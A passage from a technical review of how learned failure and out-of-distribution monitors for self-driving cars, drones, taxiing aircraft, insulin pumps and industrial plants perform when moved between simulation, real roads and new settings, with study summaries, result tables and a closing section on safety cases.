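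A monitor could also keep learning after launch. Henriksson and colleagues describe preliminary work by Stocco and others in which an anomaly detector adapted to changed conditions, raising fewer false alarms without losing its original accuracy. This could help in a new city, but a monitor that learns to accept new streets may also learn to accept frames on which the driving model fails.

### A model car and its digital twin

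In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared simulated tests with tests of a Donkey Car, a physical vehicle one sixteenth of full size. They drove it around an 11-metre track without traffic, at no more than 5 km/h. For the simulated tests, they built a virtual copy of the car and track and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate.

Stocco and colleagues tested three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained one version of each on 30 simulated laps and another on 30 physical laps, so no trained network moved from the simulator to the physical car. They measured whether a simulated test gives the same result as the equivalent physical test, which a team needs to know if it collects failures for a monitor in a simulator.

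On ordinary laps, steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the car's position on the track did for all three networks. The physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, perhaps because real images are noisier and the wheels respond with a delay. Another network estimated the physical car's position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide.

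Stocco and colleagues measured uncertainty by running each network many times on the same image, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and calculating the variance of the steering angles. Uncertainty was higher on the physical car than in the simulator for all three networks. The researchers used 64 runs per image in the simulator and only 16 on the car, which makes the physical values noisier but can't explain why they were higher on average.

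The increase in uncertainty did not match the change in driving. Epoch had the largest rise in uncertainty but the smallest change in its position on the track. Chauffeur's position changed the most, while its uncertainty rose only slightly. An uncertainty monitor with a threshold set in the simulator could therefore raise many more alarms for Epoch on the physical car, even though it drove almost as before.

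Stocco and colleagues then added 19 kinds of corruption to the camera images, each at five strengths. They counted a failure whenever the car left the track, and recorded whether it returned. The table shows their total counts for the three networks.

| Corruption | Tests per environment | Failures, simulated car | Failures, physical car | No recovery, simulated car | No recovery, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
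| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |

The overall failure rate was similar, at 69 per cent in the simulator and 72 per cent on the physical car. But the simulated car returned to the track in 45 of its 197 failures, and the physical car in only 15 of 206. A monitor trained in the simulator would learn from many brief departures from the track that are rare with the physical car. It would also underestimate the danger of changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which caused failures in 60 per cent of the simulated tests and 84 per cent of the physical ones.

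The networks' ranking carried over better than their failure counts. DAVE-2 had the fewest failures in both environments, followed by Chauffeur and then Epoch. However, two random rankings of three networks would agree one time in six.

Unlike corruptions, deliberate attacks, which add a pattern to the images to push the steering to one side, caused more failures in simulation than on the physical car. They caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated tests and 22 of 36 physical ones. Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated tests and none of its physical ones. Training a monitor on simulated attacks could therefore teach it to recognise failures that wouldn't happen on the car.

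Stocco and colleagues also used uncertainty from the simulator to choose which physical tests to run. From the tests that the simulated car passed, they selected those with uncertainty above the median of all the simulated runs, and they report that this can halve the number of physical tests. A cut-off at the median tends to discard about half of the tests whatever the score measures, so the saving is useful only if few of the discarded tests would have failed on the physical car.

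Software added the fog, snow and blur to the images in both environments. The experiment therefore shows how the two cars respond to the same artificial disturbances, but not whether artificial fog resembles real fog.

### Real snow and artificial snow

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides data for that comparison. The team drove about 700 km in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar scanner and two radars. One part of the dataset covers clear conditions, another covers real disturbances such as snow, fog and strong light, and a third contains the clear recordings with similar disturbances added by existing software.

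The same vehicle recorded all the original data, so a detector can't separate real snow from clear weather by recognising a different camera. But the real and artificial snow appear in different scenes. Real snow also has effects that Wang, Yang and colleagues say existing benchmarks leave out, such as ice or water droplets on the sensor and snow-covered cars.

The benchmark is meant for perception models, but it would also work for testing OOD detectors. Engineers could set a detector's threshold on clear frames and compare its miss rates on real and artificial snow. If it flagged nearly all the artificial snow but only half of the real snow, the simulated test would have overstated how well it detects real snow. At the dataset's average of 67 frames per recording, its 1,604 frames of real fog come from only about two dozen recordings, so the sample is smaller than the frame count suggests.

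### Pasted objects and real obstacles

Researchers also use artificial images to test whether a detector finds unknown objects on the road. StreetHazards places unusual objects in simulated streets. Fishyscapes has one part with objects pasted into photographs and another with real obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses photographs of real objects. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) compares its own benchmark with five driving benchmarks, four with real images and one with pasted objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Shoeb and colleagues, assesses methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle images and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, both of which show real obstacles.

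The best method for pasted objects may not be the best for real obstacles. In the experiment by Bevandić and colleagues, the detector trained on Cityscapes found pasted objects much better when the objects came from another dataset. A method that responds to differences between datasets would rank high on pasted objects but could do much worse on a real tyre in the road, because the same camera records the tyre and its surroundings. Simulated streets avoid this problem, because the same software renders the object and its surroundings, but they bring back the difference between rendered and real images.

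Scoring the same methods on simulated and real images would show whether they rank similarly on both. With eight methods, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even if the rankings were identical, a threshold set on simulated images might not work on real ones, because every method could miss more objects in real images while their order stayed the same.

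A large unknown object on the road nearly always justifies an alarm, so these benchmarks are better evidence of how a monitor performs on fallen loads than of how it performs on ordinary streets in a new city.

### Driving models in unfamiliar simulations

Many driving models run only in the simulator they were built for. *PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents software that connects models trained in CARLA to other simulators and to recorded data. The paper tests eight models in three other simulators, with two scenes in each, and measures how far each drove along its route.

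The results varied widely between simulators. TransFuser v5 drove 163 m in one scene of the simulator AWSIM, further than any other model, but only 13 m in one scene of AlpaSim, the shortest distance of any model. SimLingo made no progress along the route in the same AWSIM scene but tied for the longest distance in the AlpaSim scene. Part of the difference comes from the sensors. TransFuser v5 normally uses lidar, but AlpaSim supplies no lidar data, so the software fills the missing scans with zeros.

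On real recordings from nuScenes, a CARLA-trained model steered left through a left turn but hardly pressed the accelerator. A car that barely moves is unlikely to leave the road or hit anything, so a failure predictor trained on simulated crashes would have no examples of this failure.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses only CARLA but controls the scenes more closely, with 100 pairs of routes that share the same location and traffic. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation, and the other changes one aspect of it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the changed routes.

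A perception monitor cannot catch some of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so it makes no perception errors, yet its success rate still fell by 32 per cent. In another case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and then drove into it at full speed, so a monitor that checked only the detections would have had no error to flag.

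The benchmark also includes harmless changes, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, where the car should drive on. Running an OOD detector on these routes would show how often it stops a car unnecessarily. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads.

### Which tests cross from simulation to reality

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) makes the most closely matched comparison of real and artificial images. The table lists it with the other tests.

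| Study | Domains | What the compared scenes share | What the study scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco, Weiss and colleagues | One simulator, in ordinary and changed weather | The track | A monitor |
| Stocco and colleagues | A simulator and a physical model car | The track and the artificial disturbance | Steering networks and their uncertainty |
| Qiao and colleagues | CARLA, on old and new maps | Graphics and cameras | Object detectors |
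| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Real roads, with real or artificial disturbances | The vehicle and the type of disturbance | Perception models |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | From CARLA to other simulators and real recordings | Nothing | Driving models |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | CARLA, in familiar and changed situations | Location and traffic | Driving models |
| Safaei and colleagues | Real images and generated copies | Camera position and layout, frame by frame | Perception models and the evidence they use |

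SelfOracle is the only separately trained monitor in the table, and its test used only one simulator. The study with the model car comes closest to testing whether a monitor carries over from simulation to the real world, because it used uncertainty from simulated runs to predict failures of the physical car.

KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 would allow a direct test, since the artificial dataset follows the real camera's path frame by frame. Researchers could train one failure predictor on the real frames and another on the artificial copies, both for the same object detector, then score both on real frames from other drives. The difference in AUROC would show how much worse a predictor performs when it learns from simulated failures instead of real ones, with streets and traffic held constant.

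Such a test would have little data, because the 2,126 valid pairs that Safaei and colleagues count come from only five drives. If results within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, the pairs provide about as much information as 49 independent frames.

### The same output from different evidence

Safaei and colleagues used 96 of these pairs to examine how perception models reach their outputs. A steering network might give the same angle for a real image and its artificial copy but rely on lane markings in one and the sky in the other, which comparing the angles would not reveal.

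Ten image generators created the artificial copies. Each generator draws a new picture around the layout of a Virtual KITTI 2 scene. One learned only to reproduce the original artificial image. The others also learned to preserve a perception model's outputs, the evidence behind those outputs, or the types of object that supplied the evidence. The three perception models, which stayed the same throughout, were networks for steering, marking the drivable area and marking lane lines.

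To find the evidence, the method searches for a small change to the image that shifts the model's output by about 0.1. The pixels that change most count as the strongest evidence. Averaging the changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells gives an evidence map *M*. The distance between the maps of a real image *r* and an artificial image *s* is

*D* = (1/256) Σ (*M*ᵢ(*r*) − *M*ᵢ(*s*))²,

where *i* runs over the 256 cells. A value of zero means that the two maps are identical.

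Safaei and colleagues tested this measure on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. On 60 test frames, both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The patch-reading copy's evidence map had 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original network's map as the other copy's map was. The measure can therefore detect a network that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar check did not work for the other two models.

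If matching outputs implied matching evidence, the distance between maps would fall as agreement between outputs rose, and the rank correlation between the two would be strongly negative.

| Perception model | Correlation in the main test (95% interval) | Correlation in two other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.02 |

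All the correlations are weak, and the one for steering in the main test has the wrong sign. Three of the generators produced poor images, but leaving them out did not strengthen the link between outputs and evidence. The artificial image's resemblance to its target did not reliably predict the evidence either.

The outputs rarely matched well, which limits what these correlations show. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, so the correlations mostly come from comparing poor matches with worse ones. In some cases the outputs agreed closely but the evidence differed, including one where the steering outputs agreed at 0.94. Safaei and colleagues found that 14.8 per cent of their comparisons had a relatively good match in image and output but a relatively poor match in evidence. If the two kinds of match were unrelated,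 the expected share would be 13.5 per cent.

The evidence maps also depend on the method used to compute them. Safaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler method that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The result for the drivable area is the most convincing of the three, because an unreliable measure correlates weakly with almost anything.

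A difference in the evidence a network uses would matter to a monitor when a scene disturbed only one kind of evidence. Suppose a lane network relies on kerbs in simulated images and on painted lines in real ones. Worn paint would then cause failures on the road that never occurred in the simulator, and a failure predictor trained in the simulator would have no examples of them. Across the 96 pairs, poles, traffic lights and vegetation carried less weight in the artificial images than in the real ones, though small objects such as traffic lights cover too few grid cells for a precise estimate.

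None of the nine generators trained to preserve evidence produced significantly closer evidence maps than the basic one. An earlier study by the same group found an improvement, but it adjusted the generator in a simpler way and used a different test, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to single-camera images, ten generators, three perception models and the scenes they tested. The main test covers three drives and the additional test covers two, all from the same pair of datasets. They did not test image sequences or the effect on a car's driving. They recommend using evidence maps to find simulated scenes that need closer review, and warn that a small distance does not show that a model is safe on the road.

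## Monitors in other cyber-physical systems

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and controls a physical process. Besides cars, examples include drones, taxiing aircraft, insulin pumps and water plants. These systems also have learned monitors and few recorded failures, and researchers can test the monitors at several airports, on several patients or in several plants. Such tests could show whether monitors outside road driving also perform worse in a new setting, but few studies score the same monitor in both its original setting and a new one.

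### A camera monitor at new airports

The closest parallel to a road camera is the wing camera used by TaxiNet, a network that helps steer a small aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) built a monitor that uses the same image to predict whether the aircraft will leave the runway.

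All the images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. Gupta and colleagues took about a million combinations of position and heading, rendered the camera image for each and recorded TaxiNet's steering command. They used these commands to calculate which starting points lead the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds, and counted the images from those points as failures. The training set has 240,000 images from three airports, at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies.

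They then tested the monitor at 5 p.m. at the same three airports and two new ones. Each cell gives the result for clear skies, then overcast skies.

| Airport | In training data | Miss rate | Share of all images judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake (KMWH) | Yes | 8.5%, 7.8% | 4.1%, 3.0% |
| Atlanta (KATL) | Yes | 2.6%, 4.1% | 1.8%, 2.0% |
| Eielson (PAEI) | Yes | 6.8%, 6.3% | 2.3%, 2.0% |
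| Newark (KEWR) | No | 3.7%, 5.8% | 3.7%, 3.3% |
| San Francisco (KSFO) | No | 9.7%, 9.4% | 10.3%, 9.4% |

The monitor did about as well at Newark as at the training airports, but at San Francisco it made roughly four times as many errors as the training-airport average. Because the error rate is a weighted average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, the false-alarm rate was at most 4.1 per cent at the training airports and at least 10.3 per cent at San Francisco under clear skies. The miss rate was also higher there than at any training airport. A misplaced threshold would normally raise one rate and lower the other, so the monitor probably also became worse at ranking the images.

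The home score comes from images taken at 5 p.m., an hour missing from the monitor's training data. The monitor might have scored higher on held-out images from the training hours, which would make the transfer gap larger. Every airport was tested at the same hour, so the time of day does not explain the difference between them.

This result is relevant to roads because the camera and the monitored model stayed the same while the place changed. But runways have no junctions or pedestrians, and their markings look similar across airports. Gupta and colleagues found that the monitor had learned to treat images from near the runway's edge as dangerous, a rule that should work at most airports. A road monitor must recognise many more kinds of failure, so its performance could drop more in a new place. Two new airports are also too few to show how much airports differ.

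The failure labels could be useful on roads too. They mark images that lead the aircraft off the runway, whether or not TaxiNet's estimate was accurate. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a follow-up, compared them with labels based on the size of TaxiNet's error. The error-based labels were too cautious in some places, apparently because the steering could compensate for the error, and too optimistic in others. In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops, which is a perception error but puts the car in no danger. A monitor trained on every detection error would learn to raise an alarm in that case.

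### A drone monitor that did better away from home

In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) tested a drone monitor called Superialist on flights from two test generators, which are programs that search for obstacle layouts likely to cause trouble. The drone has a single forward-facing camera, so it must turn to look for a way around an obstacle. When its avoidance software cannot settle on a path, its heading commands swing back and forth.

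Superialist takes only these commands as input. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct five-second windows of them from normal flight, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four consecutive windows exceeds a threshold. MazraehKhatiri set the threshold using the training data and kept it for both test sets. Three people used a plot of each test flight's path to label the flight as hesitant or not, and as safe or unsafe.

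| Measure | Generator that supplied the training data | Other generator |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Hesitant flights: miss rate, false-alarm rate | 16%, 1.9% | 7%, 1.9% |
| Hesitant flights: F1 score | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| Unsafe flights: miss rate, false-alarm rate | 48%, 10.4% | 13%, 10.4% |
| Unsafe flights: F1 score | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| Share of flights that were unsafe | 13% | 25% |

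The transfer gap is negative for both tasks. Unsafe flights were more common in the second set, which raises the F1 score, but prevalence alone cannot explain why the miss rate fell from 48 to 13 per cent. The mix of failures also changed, with hesitation in 64 per cent of unsafe flights in the first set and 89 per cent in the second. In the unsafe flights without hesitation, the drone flew too close to an obstacle while its commands looked normal.

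The holdout was also harder by design. MazraehKhatiri took its layouts from the beginning and end of the search so that they would differ from the training layouts. The three labellers disagreed more often about these flights. However, the 48 per cent is very uncertain, because the holdout contains only 25 unsafe flights. Each layout was flown nine times, so these flights could come from as few as three layouts.

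Both sets use the same drone and simulator, with static obstacles, so the change between them is much smaller than a move to a new city. A monitor whose only input is heading commands cannot respond directly to unfamiliar buildings or a different camera. Within one dataset, the output-only monitors of Advani and colleagues matched or beat monitors with access to internal features. The drone result is a reason to test whether output-only monitors also carry over better to a new city.

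### Insulin pumps and new patients

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it through a pump. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that checks each dose before the pump delivers it. Experts write the rules, such as one against giving more insulin when glucose is low and falling, and the monitor learns the thresholds from data.

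In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), Zhou and colleagues used two patient simulators, T1DS2013 and Glucosym, the latter containing models of ten real adults with type 1 diabetes. They trained and tested monitors separately in each simulator, so their results don't show how a monitor trained in one would perform in the other. However, a method's holdout score can depend heavily on the simulator. A small neural network missed 7 per cent of hazards in Glucosym and 56 per cent in T1DS2013, while the rule-based monitor missed 2 and 3 per cent.

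The same study also tested transfer between patients. Thresholds learned from a random 70 per cent of the patients gave miss and false-alarm rates of 8 per cent each on the remaining patients. Thresholds learned for each patient individually gave a miss rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The difference between these results measures the loss against a monitor trained on the target patient. The transfer gap cannot be calculated because Zhou and colleagues do not report how the shared thresholds performed on new data from the patients used to learn them. The test group was only three of the ten patients.

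The comparison supports tuning a monitor to each city, as one would to each patient, but such tuning needs examples of failures, and a company entering a new city starts with only fault-free data. Zhou and colleagues produced failures by injecting faults into the simulated controller. When they learned the thresholds from fault-free data instead, the monitor missed 27 per cent of hazards, up from 2 per cent.

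The monitor also relies on correct sensor data. It checks whether a dose suits the measured glucose, so it could accept a dangerous dose if the measurement were wrong. A road perception monitor has to catch this kind of measurement error.

### Industrial plants and new attacks

Monitors in water and power plants look for cyberattacks and faults in sensor readings or network traffic. Researchers often use three public datasets: SWaT, from a water treatment plant; WADI, from a water distribution system; and HAI, which combines real equipment with simulated power generation. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives the share of anomalies as 12.1 per cent in SWaT, 5.8 per cent in WADI and 4.0 per cent in HAI. HAI's test data cover 284,400 seconds, of which about 11,400 are abnormal, but these come from only 50 attacks. The number of separate events matters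 more than the number of seconds, as with frames from the same drive.

The best evidence from industry concerns new kinds of failure rather than new plants. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) re-examined intrusion detectors with reported detection rates above 99 per cent. In the usual random split, every type of attack appears in both the training and test data. When Kus and colleagues left one type out of training, detection at the same plant fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 per cent for some types.

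The size of that drop is weak evidence about cameras, because network attacks differ from perception errors and an attacker may deliberately choose something new. But the experimental design would be easy to reuse. Engineers could remove every missed cyclist from a failure predictor's training data and then measure how many missed cyclists it catches. If it caught few, a city with unfamiliar kinds of failure would be a serious risk, even if the predictor scored well on the ordinary holdout.

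Studies that change the plant are harder to interpret. *IPAL* (2021) applied detectors first evaluated on SWaT to WADI and to HAI's boiler. On the boiler, the detector TABOR flagged most of the data as abnormal, while Seq2Seq-NN found two attacks and raised five false alarms. The study seems to have retrained the detectors for each plant, so its results show how well the methods suit a new plant, not how well a trained monitor transfers.

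Wang (2026), in *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained detectors in one plant and tested them in another, moving between a gas system and a water storage system. Ordinary classifiers averaged 33 to 52 per cent accuracy. A method that also used unlabelled data from the new plant to match typical operating states reached 84 per cent. But the type of attack changed along with the plant, and Wang gives no scores for the original plant, so we don't know how much accuracy was lost by changing plants. Two plants can also have entirely different sensors, which makes the change bigger than moving the same car to another city.

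### Monitoring the safety margin

All these comparisons measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar or dangerous situations. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose predicting whether the system will break a stated safety rule, regardless of how familiar its inputs are.

In their first example, they trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole upright.

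For a car, the rule might be to stay more than 0.3 m from every wall over the next five time steps. The safety margin *ρ* is the smallest distance to a wall in that period, minus 0.3 m, so a negative margin means the car breaks the rule. A neural network uses the car's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five, which gives a predicted margin *ρ̂*.

Because the predicted margin may be too optimistic, the monitor subtracts an allowance *C* from it and raises an alarm if the result is negative. With a predicted margin of 0.4 m, the car continues if the allowance is 0.3 m, but the monitor raises an alarm if the allowance grows to 0.5 m.

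Adaptive conformal prediction sets the allowance while the car drives:

1. After five steps, the monitor calculates the actual margin and records the error, *ρ̂* − *ρ*.
2. It sets *C* so that a share *δ*ₜ of the recorded errors is larger than *C*. The starting share is 10 per cent.
3. If the latest error is larger than *C*, it sets *e*ₜ to 1, and otherwise to 0.
4. It updates the share with *δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(0.1 − *e*ₜ), where *γ* is 0.005.

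An error larger than the allowance lowers *δ* by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, while any other error raises *δ* by 0.0005. These changes balance when one error in ten exceeds the allowance. This feedback works for any sequence of errors, whereas ordinary conformal prediction fixes its threshold in advance and needs exchangeable data.

The guarantee holds only on average over time. With these settings, the share of steps with too large an error can exceed 10 per cent by up to 21/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. Over 200 steps, the longest run of the small car in the study, the share could reach 20.5 per cent. Because the guarantee counts all steps, not just dangerous ones, the monitor could satisfy the guarantee even if a collision lay ahead on 5 per cent of steps and it missed every one.

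Incremental learning is meant to improve the predictions so that the allowance can stay small. The monitor saves the stretches of driving where its prediction was badly wrong and groups similar ones. Engineers then train an additional predictor for each group. While driving, the monitor picks the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent movements. It keeps the original predictor, so it can still handle ordinary conditions.

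### Recall and precision under shift

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small car drives through corridors using 21 lidar rays, and in the other a race car shares a track with other vehicles. The table gives recall, then precision.

| Conditions | Ordinary conformal prediction | Adaptive | Adaptive, with incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, as in training | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.90, 0.56 | not given |
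| Small car, five lidar rays missing | 0.56, 0.85 | 0.56, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.76 |
| Small car, strong lidar noise | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.61 | 0.98, 0.79 |
| Race car, one other car as in training | 0.96, 0.74 | 0.96, 0.75 | not given |
| Race car, up to five other cars | 0.90, 0.67 | 0.97, 0.54 | 0.98, 0.59 |

The adaptive monitor's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.56 when five rays were missing, although its guarantee still held. Recall rose slightly in the other two shifts, so the transfer gap depended on what had changed.

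Incremental learning restored recall to 0.94 with the missing rays, but only after the predictor had trained on drives with the same fault. The last column therefore shows how well retraining on the target works, not how well the monitor performs under an unseen shift. On the crowded race track, about four in ten alarms were still unjustified.

The larger problem with using this monitor on roads is that it needs error-free information about the map, the car's own state and all obstacles. The missing lidar rays affected the network that steered the car, but the monitor still received exact positions. Lin and colleagues deliberately assume error-free information to separate safety monitoring from object detection.

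On a real road, pedestrians' positions come from the perception model. If it misses a pedestrian, the predicted margin is too wide, and so is the "actual" margin calculated five steps later. The recorded error stays small, so the allowance does not grow, and no alarm sounds. The method could help when a planner steers towards an obstacle the car has detected, but it cannot replace a monitor that checks perception. An independent sensor could supply some of the missing positions, though the guarantee would then depend on that sensor's errors.

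### The case against detecting and abstaining

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue against systems that detect unfamiliar data and then refuse to act on them. Such systems raise needless alarms when the model could have handled the data. In hospitals, too many alarms have led staff to stop responding properly, which endangers patients. Refusing to act is also a poor option when no human can take over.

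The objection is strong for a new city, where an OOD detector may flag almost every frame, as Keser and colleagues' monitor did on Indian streets. But abstaining is sometimes the safest choice. If fog hides the road, a car may have no reliable position from which to calculate a safety margin, and an OOD detector can still flag the image as unusual.

Lin and Lee prefer to repair the input. In one of their examples, a learned program applies a sequence of changes to an image, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, until the image is closer to the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers in bad weather and on corrupted images. It might help a road camera with rain or glare, but adjusting contrast won't make an unfamiliar junction look like those in the training data.

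## Records from road fleets and the use of monitor scores in safety cases

Public driving datasets mostly record human drivers, so they contain few moments when a car driving itself had trouble. Companies that test automated vehicles record such moments as disengagements, when the system hands control to the human driver or the driver takes over. These records provide real-road data for training and testing failure predictors. An operator launching in a new city would then have to show how far the predictors' scores apply there.

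### Disengagements around Munich

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) proposed learning from earlier disengagements to predict new ones. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) developed the idea with recordings from BMW test vehicles. These vehicles had 2,549 disengagements in six months on city streets and highways near Munich, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow. The car's safety system triggered some of them, and the safety driver triggered the others.

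Kuhn used the ten seconds before each disengagement as an example of failure, and an equal number of random ten-second stretches of undisturbed driving as examples of success. One predictor uses the car's motion (speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn), another uses images from the front camera, and a third uses the paths the car planned. Each needs three seconds of data, so the earliest prediction comes seven seconds before the disengagement. A combined predictor averages the three outputs. All of them predict failures of the driving system as a whole, so planning errors count as well as perception errors.

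To compare all the predictors, Kuhn added another month of driving, which brought the number of disengagements to 2,624.

| Input | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature and length of the planned paths | 0.779 | not given |
| The car's motion | 0.852 | 78.8% |
| Full planned paths | 0.872 | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 0.915 | 85.1% |
| Motion, planned paths and images | 0.956 | 89.1% |

The combined predictor caught over 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15 per cent. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (2022) describes an earlier version that used only motion and images. That version was more than 85 per cent accurate at the same lead time, with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent.

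Kuhn also tested two methods that don't learn from failures. One compares the car's steering with that of a separately trained network, and the other measures how much five such networks disagree. The methods' AUROCs were only 0.578 and 0.635. None of these networks was part of BMW's driving system, so their disagreement may have had little to do with which situations BMW's system handled poorly.

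All these scores come from test data drawn from the same source as the training data. Kuhn used 80 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing, but does not state how he assigned sequences to each set. He does not report holding out any route or town. A test failure could therefore come from the same drive, junction or building site as a training failure.

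Kuhn also used the test sequences to choose the input length. He compared five lengths, from one to five seconds, and kept three seconds for the later experiments because it scored best. With only five options, this probably inflated the score only slightly, but the test data were no longer untouched. He could have run a cleaner test by training on the first six months of driving and keeping the extra, final month for testing.

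### Clues that may not travel

Some of what the predictors learned could be specific to Munich. The car usually slowed down before a disengagement, and the motion-based predictor learned to associate low speed with failure. When the car was driving successfully, it was almost twice as fast in the stretches the predictor classified correctly as in those it wrongly flagged. In a city with slower traffic, the same predictor could raise many more false alarms even if the car drove just as well.

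Turns could cause a similar problem. The car moved left more often before disengagements, which Kuhn attributes to left turns being harder at German junctions. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, right turns cross oncoming traffic. A predictor that associates left turns with disengagements would therefore predict them on the easier turn there.

Kuhn's heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced each prediction highlight traffic lights, other cars and, in one failure, a crane. A crane is a reasonable sign of roadworks, but it could also identify one building site where the test cars often disengaged. Only a test that withheld that site from training could show which of these the monitor relied on.

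Because the data contain equal numbers of failures and successes, the accuracy figures overstate how useful the monitor would be on the road. If one ten-second stretch in a thousand ended in a disengagement, a miss rate of 14 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent would mean that only about one alarm in 175 was correct. The car would raise about 54 false alarms an hour, counting at most one per stretch, and a driver would soon ignore the alarms.

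### What public fleet records leave out

Kuhn points out that developers usually don't publish disengagement data. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* gives the lack of public data as the reason for using BMW's recordings. Regulators do publish some records. California's annual reports, for example, have listed disengagements of test vehicles with the date, the type of road and a short description of the cause. Nobody can calculate a monitor's miss rate or false-alarm rate from such a list without the sensor data and the monitor's scores.

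A company with full access to its own records can learn more, especially while safety drivers are still in the cars. If the driver takes over and the monitor has raised no alarm, the monitor has probably missed something. Kuhn considers these manual disengagements more dangerous than automatic ones, because the car would have carried on. However, he leaves separating the two kinds to future work, so his results don't show how many of the manual ones he could predict. His predictor may have caught nearly all the automatic disengagements and far fewer of the manual ones.

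Once the safety driver leaves, this source of information is lost, and the remaining recordings may come mostly from alarms. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system architecture that shows how this can happen. The system runs several perception models side by side, and one monitor excludes any model whose output is inconsistent with the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data and, when it finds one, switches the car to a simpler lidar detector with fixed rules. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can stop or steer it.

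Each alarm from either monitor also starts a recording, which engineers can use to improve the perception models. The company can also use these recordings to calculate what share of alarms were justified. To estimate the miss rate, it has to record and label a random sample of driving without alarms as well, because a missed failure triggers no recording.

### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For an automated car, that environment is its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for, such as areas, road types, weather and times of day. A monitor's test score is one piece of evidence. Whether it supports a launch in Pittsburgh, for example, depends on how well the test data represent conditions there.

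Three standards bear on this question:

- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but can't handle a situation. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field, both to check that estimate and to find new risks as conditions change.
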